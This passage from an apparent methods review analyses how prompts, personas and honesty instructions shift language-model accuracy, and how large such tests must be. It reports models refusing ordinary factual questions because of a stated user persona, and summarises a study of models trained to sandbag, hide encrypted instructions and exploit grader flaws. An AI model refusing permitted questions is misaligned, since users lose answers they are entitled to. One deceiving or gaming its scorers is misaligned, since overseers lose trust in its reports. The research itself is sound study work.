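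Fitz and colleagues relate the extraversion result to people's willingness to deceive for social gain. A multiple-choice score can't support that link without a separate check of what the model believes, like the one in the MASK benchmark. They also acknowledge a more basic limit, that each description has only one wording and small changes of wording can move scores a lot. To show that extraversion matters, they would need to test several different lists of adjectives.

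### When users describe themselves

The prompts in the experiments so far tell the model who it is. Users also tell models about themselves, and Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested whether this changes the answers to factual questions, which it should not. For example, a user might say they are an aspiring shipbroker and then ask where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine.

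They used six models and five benchmarks, from which they had removed any questions that looked subjective. This left between 439 and 995 questions per benchmark. (The table of sizes lists 895 for one of them, TabFact, but only 995 fits the reported accuracies and the share of questions removed.) The main experiment compares no persona with two kinds of persona. One fits the question, such as a trainee in the field, and the other comes at random from a large public collection. Here are some of the accuracies, in percent:

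| Benchmark | Model | No persona | Fitting persona | Random persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Claude Sonnet 3 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

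Across all models and benchmarks, random personas caused a significant loss in 11 of 30 comparisons and a significant gain in none. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results. Sonnet 3.5 lost 9 points on PubMedQA, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points even on the pessimistic assumption that pairing the answers by question did not narrow it. Personas that fit the task produced four significant gains and two significant losses.

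The design has an advantage over that of Fitz and colleagues because the personas vary from question to question, so the result averages over hundreds of descriptions instead of depending on one. Akpinar and colleagues can therefore draw conclusions about unrelated personas in general, at least on these models.

Their McNemar's test results can also be used to estimate how many questions were discordant, which few experiments report. For DeepSeek-R1 on PubMedQA, a gain of 22 questions out of 809 was significant, so at most about 16% of the questions were discordant. For Sonnet 3.5 on SimpleQA, a gain of 28 out of 993 was not significant, so about a fifth or more were discordant. It therefore looks reasonable to plan a prompt test on the assumption that 20% of questions will be discordant (d = 20%).

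#### A system prompt that asks for accuracy

All these results come from models with a system prompt telling them to be "an objective question-answering assistant" that gives accurate, clear and concise responses. Akpinar and colleagues had first tested three Claude models with and without this prompt. On SimpleQA, a random persona changed Sonnet 3's accuracy by 89% without the system prompt and by 58% with it. For Sonnet 3.5, the system prompt reduced the change from 22% to 0.3%.

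These percentages are relative to the accuracy without a persona, so some look bigger than they are. The 58% fall is from 12.2% to 5.1%, or 7 points. The 0.3% change is a single question. For fitting personas, Akpinar and colleagues report that the system prompt reduced Sonnet 3.5's change on GPQA from 4.5% to 1.2%. The 1.2% is three questions out of 439, and the 4.5% must be around eleven. At d = 20%, the smallest detectable difference on 439 questions is about 6 points, or 26 questions, so both changes could easily be noise.

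The benefit of the system prompt is a difference between two differences. If the two are independent and equally noisy, its variance is the sum of theirs, so detecting a benefit of a given size takes twice as many questions as detecting a single difference of that size. The SimpleQA results are large enough to be convincing anyway. They show that the system prompt made accuracy more stable, but they don't show that it raised accuracy, because a prompt that had no effect on questions without a persona could do just as well on this test.

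#### Errors or refusals

Akpinar and colleagues also examined 2,000 cases in which a random persona had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 cases the model claimed not to know the answer. In 206 it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 229 it withheld information because of the user's presumed intentions. These groups can overlap. When an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a model replied that its knowledge was focused on dentistry.

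Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from models that stopped answering. The same random personas might look harmless or even useful on a measure of truthfulness.

Stronger models generally lost less accuracy, but not with every persona. The persona of a user who believes anything they read lowered Sonnet 3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 87.6% to 49.4%, but lowered Sonnet 3.5's by only half a percentage point. On SimpleQA, the same kind of persona lowered Sonnet 3.5's accuracy from 31.5% to 14.5%, and a sceptical persona lowered it to 16.0%.

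### Honesty prompts on models made to lie

None of these experiments asked a model to be honest when it had a reason not to be. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did so in November 2025. Besides the multiple-choice setting in which the user seems to intend harm, they used four others:

- a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password,
- a model trained to follow encrypted instructions and to deny that it has any,
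- a model trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim,
- questions from MASK, which put the model under pressure to misstate a fact.

All the models are versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompts range from a statement that the assistant is completely honest to 128 examples of honest and other replies. In one unusual prompt, the assistant refuses to answer and says that the user surely has some guesses. The model then writes the user's next message.

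Across the five settings, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Further training (fine-tuning) on examples of honest behaviour raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt to the fine-tuned models raised it to 65%. Prompting alone also helped, but more in some settings than in others. The model with the hidden aim was honest 10% of the time with prompting alone, compared with 36% with fine-tuning.

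#### Five settings or five hundred questions

The error bars on these averages are the combined standard errors of the five settings, divided by five. This calculation treats the settings as fixed, so the bars show how much the averages might change with new questions in the same five settings.

By that measure, precision is not hard to achieve. With 100 questions in each setting, the standard error is at most 5 points for each setting and at most 2.2 points for the average over five settings. Even without pairing, a gain of 13 points would be about four standard errors.

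The number of settings is a much tighter limit. Suppose the gain from a prompt varies between settings with a standard deviation of 20 points, which seems plausible given how unevenly the methods performed. The average gain over five settings then has a standard error of 9 points. With only five values, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors, or 25 points, each way. A gain of 13 points would therefore not be significant evidence of a gain in new settings, even with a million questions in each of the five. This calculation is also generous, because it treats the settings as a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, whereas the researchers picked them for variety.

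The experiment is good evidence that honesty prompts reduce lying in some situations, including a few where training had taught the model to lie. Adding twenty settings with fifty questions each would give a better estimate of how much the prompts help in general than adding a thousand questions to the five existing settings.

One of the five settings also favours any new prompt because of how its questions were chosen. For the questions with a harmful user, Wang and colleagues kept only those that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered wrongly under pressure, so the model's honesty score there starts at zero and can only rise. The score would not fall if a new prompt made the model lie about questions it used to answer honestly, because the set excludes those questions. *TruthfulQA* used a less strict version of this filter.

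Wang and colleagues also report how often at least one of several answers is honest. In every setting except the encrypted one, four answers under the best honesty prompt did better on this measure than one answer from the fine-tuned model. Part of this advantage comes from the extra attempts, because a model that is honest 20% of the time will give at least one honest answer in four about 59% of the time. This is useful to an auditor who can check each confession, but an ordinary user receives only one answer and cannot tell whether it is honest.

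### Where the results agree and conflict

| Study | Models | Questions | Prompts | Main result | Claim that the size supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 9 open models | 2,410 | 162 roles in 4 wordings | No role significantly better than none | A typical role is unlikely to add 3 points |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 9 open models | 21,575 in 27 tasks, answered once | Expert roles, names, colours | Tailored roles help slightly, irrelevant details often hurt | Small average effects, but few small effects on single tasks |
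| Hu and colleagues | 6 | MMLU | 12 roles at 3 lengths | 71.6% falls to 68.0% (short) or 66.3% (long) | On the full MMLU, a loss with these descriptions |
| Meincke and colleagues | 2 | 198, answered 100 times | 4 wordings | Polite against commanding: +6.6 points (2.0 to 11.1) on one model, −4.0 (−8.1 to 0.0) on the other | Precise claims about these 198 questions |
| Fitz and colleagues | 3 | 817 | 1 wording per level of each trait | High extraversion costs 4.6 to 9.4 points | Effects above about 5 points, for these descriptions |
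| Akpinar and colleagues | 6 | 439 to 995 in each of 5 benchmarks | Many different user personas | Random personas: 11 significant losses in 30 comparisons | Losses of about 4 points on the larger benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | Versions of 2 Claude models | 5 settings | 7 honesty prompts | 52% honest rises to 65% when added to fine-tuning | A gain in these settings, not in new ones |

The role experiments give no reason to expect an expert role to add several points of factual accuracy, but their results conflict on whether it does harm. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found mostly neutral or slightly positive effects, while Hu and colleagues found losses of 3.6 points or more. Benchmark size does not explain the conflict, since an average loss that large would have been obvious over 21,575 questions.

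The models and the wordings are more likely reasons. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a single short sentence, often tailored to the question, whereas Hu and colleagues gave each of their twelve roles a generated description and found that longer descriptions did more damage. Both Hu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues found that models normally differ a lot, and that Llama models are among the more sensitive. Running both sets of wordings on the same models and questions would settle this, and would take only about 1,200 questions at d = 20%.

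Honesty prompts appear to work far better than roles, but the two kinds of experiment measure different things. In Wang and colleagues' settings, the model usually knows the truth and has a reason to hide it, so a prompt can get it to say what it knows. On MMLU or GPQA, a model that gets a question wrong usually lacks the knowledge, which a role can't supply. The 13-point gain in Wang and colleagues' tests therefore doesn't show how an honesty instruction would affect scores on MMLU or GPQA.

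A change in how often the model declines to answer can also reverse a result. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3, most of the helpful prompt's gain in truthfulness came from answers like "I have no comment". In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, similar behaviour lowered accuracy. The multiple-choice form of *TruthfulQA*, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues and Fitz and colleagues both used, gives no credit for abstaining, so a prompt that led a model to admit ignorance would not raise its score.

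The models named here all date from spring 2025 or earlier. Akpinar and colleagues' comparison of Sonnet 3 with Sonnet 3.5 suggests that some of these effects shrink as models improve, so a sample size copied from one of these experiments may be too small to detect them in a current model.

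## Variance studies: repeated answers, reworded prompts and picking the best

Two testers can try the same honesty instruction on the same 200 questions and get different results. The model may answer differently the second time, the testers may have worded the instruction differently, or one of them may have tried ten instructions and reported only the best. Readers can't tell how large any of these errors is from the number of questions alone.

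### Measuring the randomness of answers

In an early study of variation in benchmark scores, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation between the copies' scores was 2.15 points on COPA (100 questions), 1.11 points on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and 0.21 points on HellaSwag (10,042 questions). Because these figures compare ten different models, they don't show how much one model's answers vary.

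Sida Wang used question-by-question results for many pairs of models to measure directly how much of the variance in a paired comparison comes from the randomness of the answers and how much from the choice of questions. The data include about 1,000 answers to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Randomness usually contributed more, and on MATH500 it typically made up more than four fifths of the variance.

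On HumanEval, for a typical pair of models that each solve about half of the problems, the smallest gap that reaches significance depends on the method:

| Comparison | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

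Pairing or averaging alone leaves one source of error in place, which is why the combination helps so much.

Repeats may help even more in a test of two prompts, because the same model answers under both. The closest case in Wang's data is a pair of training runs that started from the same saved model and were tested on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging the results of five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

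Wang also found that when two models have a similar accuracy p, the variance of their difference scores is usually close to p(1 − p). Testers without pilot data can use this value as a first guess at d, the share of discordant questions, which is about 24% when accuracy is 60% and about 9% when it is 90%.

The proposed explanation is that a model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, with a minority in between. If so, running the same prompt twice at 60% accuracy would give one right and one wrong answer on about 24% of questions. Most of the questions on which two prompts differ in an ordinary test could then be noise that repeated runs would remove. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for truthfulness.

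A tester who runs the whole test five times can measure the randomness more accurately by calculating the variance of the five answers to each question, and averaging over the questions, than by calculating the variance of the five totals. If there are 100 questions and the model gets each one right half the time, the variance estimated question by question is typically off by about 3%. The estimate from the totals is typically off by about 70%, because five totals are very few.

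Error bars based only on reruns leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, reflect only repeated attempts at the same tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing recalculated the intervals to include the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that supplies the system prompt and tools), they separated none of the pairs.

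### Dividing a budget between questions and answers

The best number of repeats depends on what a question costs. Suppose that writing and checking one question costs q, and that producing and grading one pair of answers, one under each prompt, costs a. With K pairs per question, n questions cost n(q + Ka). In Miller's notation, the variance of the measured gain is

(ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K) / n.

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

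K = √( (σ²_A + σ²_B)/ω² × q/a ).

For example, suppose d is 20% and randomness accounts for four fifths of the variance, as on MATH500. Then σ²_A + σ²_B is 0.16 and ω² is 0.04. If a question costs $5 and a pair of answers 5 cents, the best K is √(4 × 100) = 20. With a budget of $1,000, the options look like this:

| Answers per question under each prompt | Questions | Smallest detectable difference |
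|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 8.9 points |
| 5 | 190 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 167 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7 points |

Collecting five answers per question instead of one means giving up only eight questions. Beyond five, the exact number of answers matters little, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough.

If the questions already exist, q is zero, and repeated answers are a waste until every question has been used. The same $1,000 would pay for one pair of answers to each of 20,000 existing questions, which would lower the smallest detectable difference to 0.9 points.

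In an experiment on MMLU, Messing estimated models' accuracy from a pool of 200 questions, with budgets of various sizes. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that asked new questions until they ran out and then reworded them. Asking each question only once, in a single wording, worked well until the questions ran out, but then the error stopped falling. At the larger budgets, it was about twice the error of the plan with rewording.

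Messing and Wang measured different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. Messing estimated the score of one model at a time, and about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions. In a paired comparison, most of those differences cancel, so randomness makes up a much larger share of the remaining variance.

### Temperature zero

Several of the role and politeness experiments set the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness of the answers. Miller warns against this, and Wang's results for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, support the warning. The total error was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 most of it came from the randomness of the answers, which repeating each question can reduce, but at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions, so repeats would help less.

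A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found standard deviations of up to nine points in accuracy at temperature zero, caused by the computing systems that ran the models.

Even when the answers repeat exactly, the model may give the true answer only a slightly higher probability than a popular myth. A trivial edit to the prompt could then change the answer, and the question would count as discordant. The safest choice is to test at the temperature that people will use, with several answers per question.

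### How far rewording moves a score

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies of prompt wording. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing a prompt's format could move the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 points on a task. That was the largest difference in their study, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical rewording matters. Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) found that rankings of models under different wordings often agreed only weakly.

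Later work disputes how much of this variation comes from the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve wordings for each. They scored the answers in the traditional way, with fixed rules or by the probability of each option, and then with a language model as grader. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation between wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5. The traditional method had marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form.

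Grading answers doesn't always require a language model. On a mathematics benchmark whose rules recognise equivalent expressions, rule-based scores were about as stable as those from a language model grader. A truthfulness prompt may change how the model phrases its answers, and a rigid scoring rule can make that change look like a gain or loss in truthfulness.

Hua and colleagues also had people judge one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked in all twelve wordings, for 600 answers per benchmark. The twelve answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of questions overall, 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond. The agreement statistics imply that two wordings gave different results on at most about 9% of questions overall and 17% on GPQA Diamond.

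Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has a minimal effect on correctness. That is fair for average scores, where changes in opposite directions cancel. But discordance between prompts that ask for the same thing can be 9% or even 17%, a large part of the 20% assumed when comparing two prompts that ask for different things.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects in some newer models. They altered the text of questions in ways that should not change the answer, and in some conditions added a persona or an emotional phrase. These are some of their results, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks that include *TruthfulQA*:

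| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Free paraphrase | +0.1 | −4.6 |
| Persona | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Emotional phrase | −0.6 | −4.1 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Typing errors | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Blank lines before and after | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The persona lowered GPT-5's score by 4 points, but putting spaces around the punctuation lowered it nearly as much, so the content of the persona may have had little to do with the drop. A tester who had tried only the persona would have concluded that personas lower this model's score by 4 points. Adding blank lines left the score almost unchanged, so the unaltered score wasn't a fluke.

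Testers can guard against this mistake by including an irrelevant control text, which the role experiments also needed. If an instruction to be truthful doesn't score higher than the control, they have no evidence that the request for truth caused any improvement.

Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. But the study ran each condition only once, and models with close scores can easily swap places by chance. Most of the alterations also affect the question, so the results are indirect evidence about rewording an instruction.

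One faulty wording can greatly inflate the share of variance due to wording. Messing's four wordings for MMLU accounted for 2.7% of the variance, including their interactions with questions and temperature. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers broke off before reaching one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording because it didn't ask for the same kind of answer. A tester should apply that rule before seeing the scores, so that it can't be used to drop wordings that did badly.

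### One wording or ten

Suppose the true gain from asking for honesty varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. The choice of wording then gives a test of one wording a standard error of 3 points, however many questions it uses. Averaging over ten independently chosen wordings reduces this error to 3/√10, or about 1 point.

The choice of questions adds its own error. If d is 20%, and the tester divides the questions evenly between the wordings so that the total number of answers stays the same, the smallest detectable difference is:

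| Questions | One wording | Ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 2,000 | 8.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 8.5 points | 2.9 points |

With one wording, increasing the number of questions from 400 to 10,000 improves precision by only 2 points. Ten wordings with 400 questions give a more precise result than one wording with 10,000. The figures for ten wordings slightly overstate the precision, because the tester has to estimate the variation from only ten values.

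A standard deviation of 3 points may be too pessimistic for simple paraphrases. Hua and colleagues found standard deviations of about 1 point or less between wordings for most of the models they tested on ARC-Challenge, when a language model graded the answers. At 1 point, a single wording is enough to detect a 5-point gain but is still a problem for a 2-point gain. Larger changes, such as switching the harness, can matter more. On Terminal-Bench, Messing estimates a standard deviation of 3.5 points for how much a harness favours or handicaps a particular model.

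Honesty instructions probably fall somewhere in between. "Be honest" and a paragraph about a careful professor are both requests for truth, but they differ far more than two formats of a multiple-choice question do. If the ten wordings are all paraphrases of one sentence, the result applies only to paraphrases of that sentence. A better sample would come from several people who each write an instruction without seeing anyone else's.

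### A hundred wordings for the price of two

Running every question with every wording soon becomes expensive. With 100 wordings of the prompt, which Polo and colleagues call templates, it takes 100 full runs of the benchmark. Their method, PromptEval, estimates how the 100 scores are distributed from about as many answers as two full runs. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the possible pairings of template and question, so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question appears with about the same number of templates.
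2. Run those pairings and score the answers as right or wrong.
3. Fit a model in which each template i has a quality θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty βⱼ. The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).
4. Use the fitted model to predict the missing results, and combine them with the real ones to estimate a score for each template.

The 100 estimated scores give the median and show how well the model does with a good or a bad template. The method can also use features of the templates' text, so results for one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

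Polo and colleagues tested the method separately within each of the 57 subjects of MMLU. An average subject has about 246 questions, so two full runs give about 490 answers, or about five per template. Five answers are far too few to score a template on their own, but they become useful because the method also uses answers from the other templates to estimate how hard each question is. In general, about 200 answers were enough for a good estimate of the median score, while the best and worst scores needed more.

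The equation assigns each template a single quality value for all questions. A truthfulness instruction may not fit this assumption, because it could correct popular myths but also make the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. PromptEval might still estimate the overall scores well, but it can't show on which questions an instruction helps or does harm.

Many testers only want to know the average effect of asking for honesty, and they don't need the equation. They can rotate ten or more wordings through the questions and take the plain average, which requires no more answers than using a single wording throughout. PromptEval is for those who also want to know how much the result depends on the wording, or which wording is best.

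### The best of ten prompts

Picking the best wording introduces a bias that neither more repeats nor an honest grader will reveal. Suppose that a tester tries ten prompts on the same 200 questions, that they are all equally good, and that any two are discordant on 20% of the questions. The expected lead of the winner follows in four steps:

1. The difference between two prompts' scores has a variance of d/n, which is 0.20/200 = 0.001.
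2. Each prompt contributes half of this, or 0.0005. The difficulty of the questions affects all ten prompts alike and drops out.
3. Each score therefore strays from the common average with a standard deviation of √0.0005, or about 2.2 points.
4. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner thus appears about 3.4 points better than the average prompt.

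All of the 3.4 points are luck. The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions:

| Prompts tried | 50 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 3.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 11.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |

The MMLU results of Polo and colleagues suggest that this can easily mislead. Within a subject, the best and worst of the 100 templates typically differed by around 10 points. For 246 questions and d = 20%, the calculation above gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the range of 100 independent draws is about five standard deviations. A spread of 10 points is therefore about what 100 equally good templates would produce. If d is only 10%, chance alone would still produce a spread of about 7 points.

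Other results from the same data fit this explanation. The spread was much smaller when Polo and colleagues averaged over all the subjects. The best templates for one model were mostly not the best for another, and only one of the 15 models, Gemma-7B-it, did notably better with the same templates across subjects. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the top 5% of scores as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, but on a set of a few hundred questions an expert would also need luck to score that high.

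Selection can inflate published rankings too. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between two models' answers, and it ranks the models with Elo ratings, as in chess. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025, a different work from Singh's study of compressed models), who report that 27 private versions of Llama 4 were tested there before launch and only the best result was published. Messing projects that with 3,464 votes per model, a typical number at launch, picking the best of 27 would add about 10 Elo points by luck with human voters, and 41 if a single language model with a single grading prompt replaced them. Averaging over three language models and five grading prompts would reduce the 41 points to 7.

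### Correcting for several comparisons

Picking the best of several prompts also produces false claims of significance. If ten new prompts are all exactly as good as the plain one, at least one will come out significantly better about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single new prompt.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten prompts, each one must be significant at 0.5% instead of 5%, so its gain must exceed 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. The Holm method compares the smallest P value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant differences.

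Either correction requires more questions. Detecting a 5-point gain at d = 20% takes about 620 questions for one prompt and about 1,050 for each of ten prompts under the Bonferroni correction. The ten prompts can share the same questions, so this takes far fewer questions than ten separate tests would.

The number of comparisons has to include everything the tester tried, including abandoned prompts, alternative scoring rules and models with disappointing results that the write-up leaves out. Messing cites a study of text labelling by language models in which Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that 31% of hypotheses led to wrong conclusions, depending on the choice of model and prompt. Someone who chose the set-up deliberately could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

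Corrections change only the threshold for significance. If a winning prompt passes the stricter test with a measured gain of 9 points, that gain is still likely to be an overestimate.

### A separate test set

Testing the winner on questions that played no part in choosing it removes the selection bias. The tester divides the questions at random, uses one part to compare all the candidates, and runs only the winner and the plain prompt on the other part. The winner's good luck doesn't carry over, so on average its measured gain on the new questions equals its true gain. Since only one candidate is tested on the second part, the result needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

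Suppose that ten prompts really differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On 200 questions, chance adds error with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2.2²), or about 3 points. The top-scoring prompt will appear about 4.6 points better than the average prompt but will truly be only about 2 points better. If the prompts were compared on 1,000 questions instead, the winner would appear 3.4 points better and truly be 2.8 points better. Using more questions to choose a prompt therefore leads to a better choice and a more accurate estimate of its benefit.

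Confirming a 2-point gain takes about 3,900 new questions at d = 20%. Someone with 400 questions in all can pick a promising prompt and check that it doesn't make answers much worse, but can't confirm a gain that small.

Two mistakes can spoil a separate test set. The first is to put questions about the same myth in both the test set and the set used to choose the prompt. A prompt that happens to suit that myth will then do well on both, so the tester should keep each cluster of related questions within one set. The second is to reuse the test set. If the tester adjusts the prompt after a disappointing result and tries again on the same questions, the test set has become another set for choosing the prompt.

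These precautions matter most when a program searches for the prompt. Some programs create new candidates by modifying the prompts that scored well in the previous round, and may test hundreds. If their errors were independent, the best of 1,000 equally good prompts would appear about 14 points better than average on 50 questions. Candidates derived from the same prompt share some of their errors, which reduces this bias, but the program also favours prompts that scored well by chance in every round.

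Polo and colleagues used PromptEval to speed up a simpler search through a fixed list of templates. They found better templates than a competing method did with the same number of answers. They judged each choice by how close its score came to the best template's score on the benchmark's own questions. That is the right measure of the search's efficiency, but anyone who plans to use the chosen prompt needs its score on questions not used in the search.

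## Crowdsourcing studies: how the questions are written

Lin and colleagues wrote the *TruthfulQA* questions themselves, but tests that need thousands of new questions usually get them through crowdsourcing, in which many paid or volunteer contributors each write a share. The number of writers, their training and the rules for rejecting questions affect how small a difference the test can detect.

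### From a subject to a finished set

A tester who orders a set of truthfulness questions has to go through these steps:

1. **Define the population.** The tester writes down which questions the result should apply to, such as health questions that adults put to a chatbot. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, for example, began one of its question sets with subjects in which many users had shown an interest. Without a definition, the population is whatever the writers happen to think of.
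2. **Recruit and train writers.** Candidates study good and bad examples and write a few trial questions, and the tester keeps the people who do this well. Each writer gets an identification number, which the analysis will need later.
3. **Write.** Writers supply a question, an answer and a link to a source that supports it. The question should have only one right answer, and that answer should not change over time. A cap on questions per writer stops a few fast workers from dominating the set.
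4. **Answer independently.** Another person answers each question without seeing the writer's answer.
5. **Adjudicate.** Where the two answers differ, a third person corrects the answer, rewrites the question or drops it.
6. **Remove duplicates**, including questions that differ only in a name or a date.
7. **Run a pilot before placing the full order.** The tester takes 100 or 200 questions through all the earlier steps and runs both prompts on them. This gives estimates of the share of discordant questions (d), the correlation between questions by the same writer, and the share of questions that fail the checks.

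Having a second person answer each question independently can remove most errors. Suppose writers and checkers each get 10% of answers wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If their wrong answers match on a third of that 1%, only about 0.4% of the questions on which they agree will have a wrong answer.

The check also rejects almost 19% of the questions. In nearly all of those, either the writer or the checker was right, so an adjudicator can recover many of them. But if the checker always finds the same faulty website as the writer, the two will agree on every wrong answer, and all of them will stay in the set.

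### A randomized trial of four protocols

Researchers usually try out their instructions to writers in small pilots and rarely publish what they learn. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomized trial instead. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to write multiple-choice questions about short passages. They assigned the workers at random to four protocols:

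- **Baseline:** workers wrote questions after reading the instructions and some examples.
- **Justification:** workers also explained what reasoning each question required and what made it hard.
- **Expert:** workers took a tutorial and then went through three small rounds of writing. After each round, three researchers graded at least four questions per worker, sent feedback and kept the top 80% of workers.
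- **Crowd:** workers followed the same course, but researchers graded only the tutorial and the first round. The best workers graded the other two.

Of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial, 20% reached the final round. Other workers then answered the questions, and a random sample of 500 questions per protocol received ten answers each. Nangia and colleagues wanted questions that are hard for models but clear to people, so they focused mainly on those on which people agreed. The last two columns below show how far people outscored two language models of the time on questions with unanimous answers.

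| Protocol | Questions collected | Cost per question | Unanimous share of the sample | Lead over RoBERTa | Lead over UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,558 | $1.75 | 71% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Justification | 1,534 | $2.00 | 65% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Crowd | 1,600 | $5.00 | 59% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Expert | 1,580 | $3.76 | 58% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

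Training with expert feedback worked best, and it also made the answers harder to guess without the question. A model that saw only the passage and the options chose the right option 69.9% of the time on the baseline set and 52.0% on the expert set.

Asking workers for justifications did not help. In a sample of 100 justifications, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of those were trivial remarks that would fit any question. Feedback from other workers was unreliable because the graders often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers graded only the first writing round, and the crowd protocol's questions became harder mainly between that round and the second.

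The trial assigned writers rather than individual questions to protocols, so the number of writers limits its precision. On the full sets, RoBERTa scored 88.8% on the baseline questions and 81.3% on those written with expert feedback. That gap is almost six standard errors if all the questions are independent, but only about 2.4 if each writer supplied 50 questions and results on the same writer's questions have a correlation of 0.1. The evidence that expert feedback makes questions harder is therefore good but not overwhelming. The unanimous subsets, with about 300 questions each, are too small to rank all four protocols.

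People also disagreed about more of the sampled questions in the harder expert set (42%) than in the baseline set (29%). A truthfulness benchmark needs clear answers more than hard questions, so a tester copying this protocol should have graders give clarity more weight. The trial can't show how best to train people to research facts, because its workers found their answers in a passage.

### A thousand questions from forty writers

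Writers have favourite subjects and habits of phrasing, so a new prompt may affect one writer's questions in similar ways. Suppose 40 writers supply 25 questions each, and the difference scores of questions by the same writer have a correlation of 0.1. By the cluster formula, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4,

so the 1,000 questions are worth 1,000/3.4, or about 294 independent ones. With the same correlation and d = 20%, other numbers of writers give these results:

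| Writers | Questions per writer | Effective sample size | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 12.5 points |
| 40 | 25 | 294 | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 526 | 5.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 714 | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |

The figures apply when all writers contribute equally, which rarely happens without a cap on questions per writer. If four of the 40 writers supplied half of the questions, the effective sample size would fall from 294 to about 128.

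More writers give a more precise test, but each one needs training. Let C be the cost of training a writer, c the cost of a question and ρ the correlation. For a fixed budget, the best number of questions per writer is

√( C(1 − ρ) / (cρ) ).

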